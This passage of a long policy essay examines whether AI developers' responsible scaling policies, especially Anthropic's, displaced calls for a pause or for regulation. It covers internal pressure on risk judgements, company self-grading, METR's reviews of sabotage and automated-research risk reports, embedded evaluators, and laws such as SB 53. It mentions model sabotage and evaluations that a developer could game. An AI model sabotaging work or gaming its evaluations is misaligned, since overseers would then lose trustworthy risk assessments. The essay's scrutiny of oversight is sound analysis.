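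Anthropic has since revised the remaining threshold. The April wording compared the pace of progress with the pace the company would expect without AI's help. If progress would have slowed from ten units a year to five, but AI kept it at ten, AI would have doubled the pace, which could have counted as crossing the threshold. Version 3.4 excludes this case because a steady pace gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration.

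### What Karnofsky thought the old policy achieved

Karnofsky's post is the most detailed inside account of how the policy worked. He thought the policy's clearest success was in making models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, software that screens users' requests and the model's answers, largely because of pressure from the policy. Installing the classifiers required cooperation from many teams with other work to do, including those that ran the product and those that handled customers' complaints about blocked requests. A published goal made it harder for any of them to put the work off. He was unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but confident that Anthropic would not have achieved it without something like the policy.

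The effect on security was more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to limit how much data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable bet, but worried that the focus on weight theft had drawn effort away from duller improvements that would protect against more kinds of attack.

The higher levels went badly. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the required security by then without a pause, possibly one lasting years, or something equally drastic. The work lost its urgency because the goals seemed out of reach. Worse, everyone knew that announcing a model had crossed a threshold would have serious consequences, and Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards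 were on track. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

This is strong evidence for the charge of self-grading, because it comes from someone who helped run the process. One way to relieve that pressure is to give the judgement to someone who wouldn't lose anything from a pause, as PauseAI's proposal would. The other is to remove what the company would lose by judging a model dangerous. Anthropic mainly chose the second, and Karnofsky expected more honest reports as a result. He may be right, but a report that a model is dangerous no longer obliges the company to stop.

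He rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked, since he had begun pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. The old rules clearly constrained the company somewhat, but the pressure came from colleagues, the board and the prospect of embarrassment, and no outsider could prevent the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly concluded that the new version depends on trust, because Anthropic can alter its contents at any time.

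### Outsiders inside Anthropic

Version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its revisions of the threshold also affect when review becomes compulsory. Williams and Freund concluded that for now the company would be "grading its own homework". Karnofsky said this was because a reviewer with access to secrets can do great damage if it judges unfairly, and because Anthropic had little experience with reviewers. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review, and Anthropic's choice of reviewer needs the Trust's approval.

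Anthropic has sought outside reviews before they were required. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts, but METR cautioned that it had taken many of the company's answers on trust and that its methods would not withstand a developer who was trying to game them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. That doesn't mean the risk was high, but it shows that a reviewer chosen by Anthropic could publicly find its work inadequate. The policy did not oblige Anthropic to change course in response.

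In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, to close the gap between what the company and evaluators know about its systems. According to Dmytro Sizov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), the six researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

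Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is limited because a bank can't send its examiners away. After Anthropic promised this access but before it began, SE Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small for the job, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, and that some METR staff had close social ties to people at AI companies. METR had disclosed those ties itself.

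Funding creates a similar problem with Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic is paying to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. The embedded teams can make it much harder for Anthropic to break a rule unnoticed or to give a misleading account of a model. But they have no vote on whether Anthropic trains its next model, and the board can still rewrite the policy without their consent.

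## Whether the policies displaced calls for a halt or for law

Calling scaling policies "cover" could mean that companies or their allies promoted them to deflect pressure to stop, or only that the policies weakened that pressure. The second claim could be true even if everyone involved was sincere, and it is easier to check because three years of politics have followed. PauseAI's leaders made neither claim plainly. Elmore came closest by remarking that building a model and then testing it was just a form of development, though other groups were much blunter.

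### The accusation of safety-washing

Connor Leahy ran Conjecture, a London company that wanted to stop all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, posted on 24 October 2023, he and a co-author identified only as Gabe argued that many people in AI safety privately thought a saner world would stop progress towards AGI, but publicly endorsed something milder to keep their influence. Leahy and Gabe called this lying because it predictably leads others to believe something false.

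RSPs were their newest example. They reported that when they argued for a halt, people kept telling them that most of the AI safety community disagreed and that there was an acceptable way to continue scaling. They singled out Paul Christiano, "whose RSPs are being used to safety-wash scaling". They were accusing Christiano of silence, and did not specify who was using his RSPs this way. Their evidence that RSPs displaced calls for a halt was their own experience of these conversations. That is some evidence, but they did not name a politician who had changed position.

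Leahy and Gabe also wrote that Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to frame a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. He made the remarks on The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), at the start of the discussion of the policy. Amodei described one extreme as building and releasing everything as fast as possible, and the other as finding the technology really scary. He called a pause "the most extreme version" of the second and said it "doesn't make much sense to me either". Leahy and Gabe reported him accurately, but they left out that he had also called unrestrained acceleration extreme and had some sympathy for the frightened side. Putting the policy between two extremes does make a pause look more like a fringe position, but it doesn't reveal much about his motives, since he may have believed what he said.

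Readers of the post objected to the word "lying". One pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't misrepresent their preference. Another doubted that most people at the companies or at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, believed that progress should stop. If they didn't, Leahy and Gabe were treating ordinary disagreement as dishonesty. These are good objections, though the wage example has a weakness, because people who never hear the campaigner mention $20 will assume that $15 is enough.

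In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil made the case to governments just before the Bletchley summit. Both worked for the campaign group ControlAI, and Miotti also worked for Conjecture, so their paper was not independent of Leahy's campaign. They wrote that the summit would be a failure if governments endorsed voluntary measures and let scaling continue until the danger was much closer. The British government had already put "responsible capabilities scaling" on the agenda. Miotti and Wasil wanted a worldwide ban on training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the limit in PauseAI's later proposal, and one international institution to do all research above that threshold. Some companies working below it would still have to produce positive evidence of safety.

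Their criticism of RSPs was partly unfair to Anthropic. They wrote that a company need not specify whether it would pause after finding a dangerous capability, but Anthropic's policy did promise a pause. They were right that nobody outside the company could enforce the promise.

In a reply to Holden Karnofsky later that month, Wasil explained how a weak measure could do harm. He said the British government wanted something to show voters, and its attention would not last. If companies offered ministers a mild solution that let them claim to have acted, the world might end up worse off than if safety advocates had united behind something stronger. He also feared that regulators would adopt the policies' default of continuing training until someone finds danger.

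### Christiano and Karnofsky reply

Christiano published his *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* on the same day as the Conjecture post. It contained much of what Leahy and Gabe had challenged him to write, though it was not a reply to them. He thought that a lasting, well-enforced global pause that also covered the production of some hardware would reduce risk more than even very good RSPs. He did not want it to be the only option, because it would be costly and seemed unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He was less sure about halting large training runs only in the West, because development might move to laxer countries and progress would be faster afterwards with more hardware available.

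He said voluntary policies do not replace regulation. Some companies would never adopt them, oversight would probably be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety than companies were likely to volunteer. He believed a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately.

Christiano expected RSPs to make regulation easier, not harder as Wasil feared, because officials could learn from working examples and the policies would make serious precautions seem normal. He said he would have had "significant reservations" about RSPs if he had thought they made regulation harder. He admitted that he was no expert and was relying partly on his impression of what policy specialists thought. In his view, the likely alternative where he had promoted RSPs was less action.

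Three days later, in *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) went further, writing that if it were all up to him, "the world would pause now". He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, above 10% if developers built AI soon and on roughly the current path. At the time, he worked at Open Philanthropy and had spent months helping to get RSPs adopted. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. This was a serious conflict of interest, since he was defending a policy under which both companies could keep training.

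Karnofsky's ideal pause would cover larger training runs, advanced chip production and algorithmic improvements. The world would lift the pause once people knew how to take a further step with negligible risk of catastrophe, then reimpose it before the next step. He thought this cycle could continue for decades.

His worry was that campaigning for such a pause might produce a partial one:

- Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others.
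- A ban might cover large training runs but not chips or algorithms, so that progress leapt ahead when it ended.
- If the rules were full of loopholes, careful people would drop out and leave development to people who worried less.

He didn't oppose every partial pause. He thought a US law that froze training runs at their current size would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement and no international agreement. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if chips and algorithms kept improving and the next administration was likely to overturn the order. He had little confidence in either judgement.

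Karnofsky called RSPs a "robustly good compromise" because people who thought the risks were remote could also support them. He thought wide agreement that some conditions would justify a pause was extremely valuable, and that it did not imply no other conditions would. He recognised that governments might treat the policies as sufficient or copy them into law. But he argued that politicians who wanted strict rules would treat the industry's rules as a minimum, and that if politicians didn't want strict rules, having conditional pauses in industry standards would be a major benefit.

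Campos objected that this was a compromise with only one side, because the people who wanted more caution had rejected it. Karnofsky replied that he had intended this, since compromising with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress. He thereby conceded part of the complaint. METR had hoped RSPs would appeal to both sides, but one of their main promoters was mostly trying to win over the people who worried less.

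Leahy and Gabe were right that prominent supporters of RSPs would have preferred something much stricter. The two posts make it hard to accuse Christiano and Karnofsky of still hiding that preference. The posts don't establish why Anthropic adopted its policy, and Leahy and Gabe offered no direct evidence about that either.

### METR's revision and the word "responsible"

METR published its explanation of RSPs on 26 September 2023. It revised the text on 26 October, two days after the posts by Christiano and Conjecture.

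| Subject | Original text | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of RSPs | One of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of major catastrophes | A significant reduction in risk compared with "business as usual", if good RSPs are widespread |
| Regulation | RSPs can serve as a testbed for later rules | The same, but voluntary commitments "will be insufficient" and RSPs are no substitute for regulation |
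| People who want a moratorium | RSPs are a "pragmatic middle ground" between them and people who think it is too early to worry | RSPs should appeal to both groups |
| What adoption should signal | That the company will recognise danger and react appropriately | Ideally, how likely the company is to do so |

METR explained in a footnote that readers had worried people would think METR considered RSPs a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could reliably achieve one. The worry was reasonable, because the text disclaimed neither view for its first month. The revision that added a disclaimer is also the clearest sign that criticism changed anything that autumn. METR did not name the readers, but their complaint closely resembles Wasil's. Nothing in the footnote connects it with PauseAI.

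Anthropic took a similar position. After Bletchley, its *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) repeated Amodei's point that the policy could be a prototype for regulation, "though crucially, not as an alternative". *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* had added that he did not want Anthropic's policy literally written into law, because it was a first attempt and almost certainly imperfect. Neither statement offered the public support for a pause in principle that PauseAI had asked of the companies at Bletchley.

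Critics also objected to the name "responsible scaling". Miotti and Wasil quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who thought it sounded like the work of the lobbying firm behind "clean coal". Christiano believed very good RSPs could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, but he thought it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction was not "responsible". Campos proposed calling scaling at that level of risk "catastrophic scaling".

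Anthropic kept the name "responsible scaling policy", but most other companies chose different ones. OpenAI called its plan a Risk-Informed Development Policy and later a Preparedness Framework, while Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI gave a technical reason for its choice, which was that capabilities can improve dramatically through better algorithms without much more scale.

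### Did the policies draw effort away from a pause?

Habryka thought the policies had displaced calls for a halt or for law. Responding in 2026 to Karnofsky's account of version 3.0, he described a choice the AI safety community had faced about three years earlier. It could try to persuade governments that progress was already too fast, or develop tests and company commitments that would trigger restrictions later. Habryka estimated that around 60% of the field's talent and funding had moved into the second approach. If so, the policies displaced calls for a slowdown among the people most likely to make them.

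The figure is only a rough impression. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, replied that only two or three of its current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Another commenter listed more than a dozen who had been around the field for years and would probably have worked on something related. A full count of METR's staff would still not show how many would otherwise have campaigned for a slowdown.

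Political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of Karnofsky's hopes, and he thought this counted even more against demanding an immediate pause than against RSPs. In 2023, he had written that he would pause the world at once. With hindsight, he thought a global pause that year would have been worse than one at the point where the original policy implied a pause, because researchers would have lost many opportunities to learn how to make AI safe. Habryka replied that he had never thought a sudden pause in 2023 was feasible. He meant measures such as taxes on chips, moratoriums on data centres and liability for developers, which he would judge by how much they slowed AI.

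RSPs could have displaced a halt only if a halt had some chance of happening. Miotti and Wasil cited polls from 2023 in which 82% of respondents preferred to slow AI development. Campaigners for stricter rules had published the polls, and a preference for slowing down is much weaker than support for a particular ban. No leading AI power was close to imposing a ban. The policies probably affected how safety advocates spent their time more than they affected what governments did.

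### From voluntary promises to law

Responsible scaling policies spread quickly through the industry. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Anthropic later pointed out that its policy had been the first of its kind. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

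Hubinger had expected the policies to lead to law. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, he argued that starting with voluntary commitments was historically one of the most effective ways to shape regulation. Once 80% of companies have accepted a safety standard, he reasoned, the obvious next step is for a government to require it of the reckless ones that haven't. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

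Amodei had mixed feelings about that bill because of Anthropic's experience with its own policy. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalled that fixed lists of safety requirements had caused trouble in that policy. Requirements that matter very little can end up taking 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A law is also harder to amend than a company's policy. Anthropic therefore concluded that the right approach at the time was to require transparency, and in 2025 it supported SB 53, a narrower California law.

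Amodei had presented the policy as a prototype for regulation, then used it to argue for postponing detailed regulation. He may have drawn that lesson honestly, since prototypes are meant to reveal faults, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, which the regulation would have restricted. This is better evidence of displacement than anything from 2023, although SB 1047 might have failed anyway.

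SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. This makes a company's commitments enforceable, but the company still writes them and can change them, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, a change that Williams and Freund call the most significant update yet to its responsible scaling policy.

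The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, goes further. A company that signs it may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. This requirement is close to a conditional pause. Signing is optional, but the code is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so how strict the requirement is depends largely on how firmly European regulators challenge those criteria.

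In 2026, Karnofsky judged that much of the most promising regulation so far amounted to "have an RSP-ish policy". He did not think any government had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under specified circumstances. One reader asked why the European code did not count. The question is fair because the code contains the condition that Karnofsky found missing, although regulators have yet to show that they would use it to stop a company.

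Hubinger was gloomier in the same discussion. He wrote that his case for RSPs had always depended heavily on their becoming regulation, which was now "extremely unlikely to happen". He concluded that people should put less weight on that case, and said that version 3.0 relied on transparency instead. "Extremely unlikely" seems too strong, given SB 53 and the European code. But he had hoped for laws that would block companies until they could show that their most powerful models were safe, and no American law does that. Wasil's prediction has held up better here because the laws that passed mostly adopted the companies' framework, although that doesn't prove that stricter laws could have passed.

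By June 2026, Amodei wanted binding rules, with compulsory outside testing of models above a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block a model's release if the risks were unacceptable. That proposal is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic used its policy to avoid all regulation. But it would mainly restrict release, whereas PauseAI wanted developers to need government approval before training. It would also require strong security, which addresses model theft but not Meindertsma's worry about something going wrong inside the company. Amodei reserved tougher measures for a time when AI might threaten humanity.

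### Holding companies to their promises

PauseAI eventually used the companies' promises in its own campaigning. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the details of its safety testing only weeks later. PauseAI argued that this broke the Seoul commitments, and in June it protested outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter from PauseAI making the same accusation. Google maintained that it was honouring its commitments.

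The letter is good evidence that PauseAI could influence politicians, but not that they accepted its charge of cover. The signatories asked Google to keep a promise, which they could do without believing that such promises served to protect scaling. The campaign also shows that a voluntary commitment can help a company's critics by giving them a standard to hold it to. Google faced embarrassment for missing that standard, but no legal penalty under the Seoul agreement.

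Some of Anthropic's critics thought that its promise to pause had won the company trust it did not deserve. In the LessWrong discussion of version 3.0, one commenter called its removal "the breaking of a meaningful promise" and said that many people had relied on it, even in choosing their careers. Habryka recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky guessed that such complaints had some truth to them, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had acted on it.

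If the critics are right, the policy reassured people who might otherwise have avoided or opposed Anthropic. That effect would fit the word "cover", though the evidence for it is a handful of recollections.
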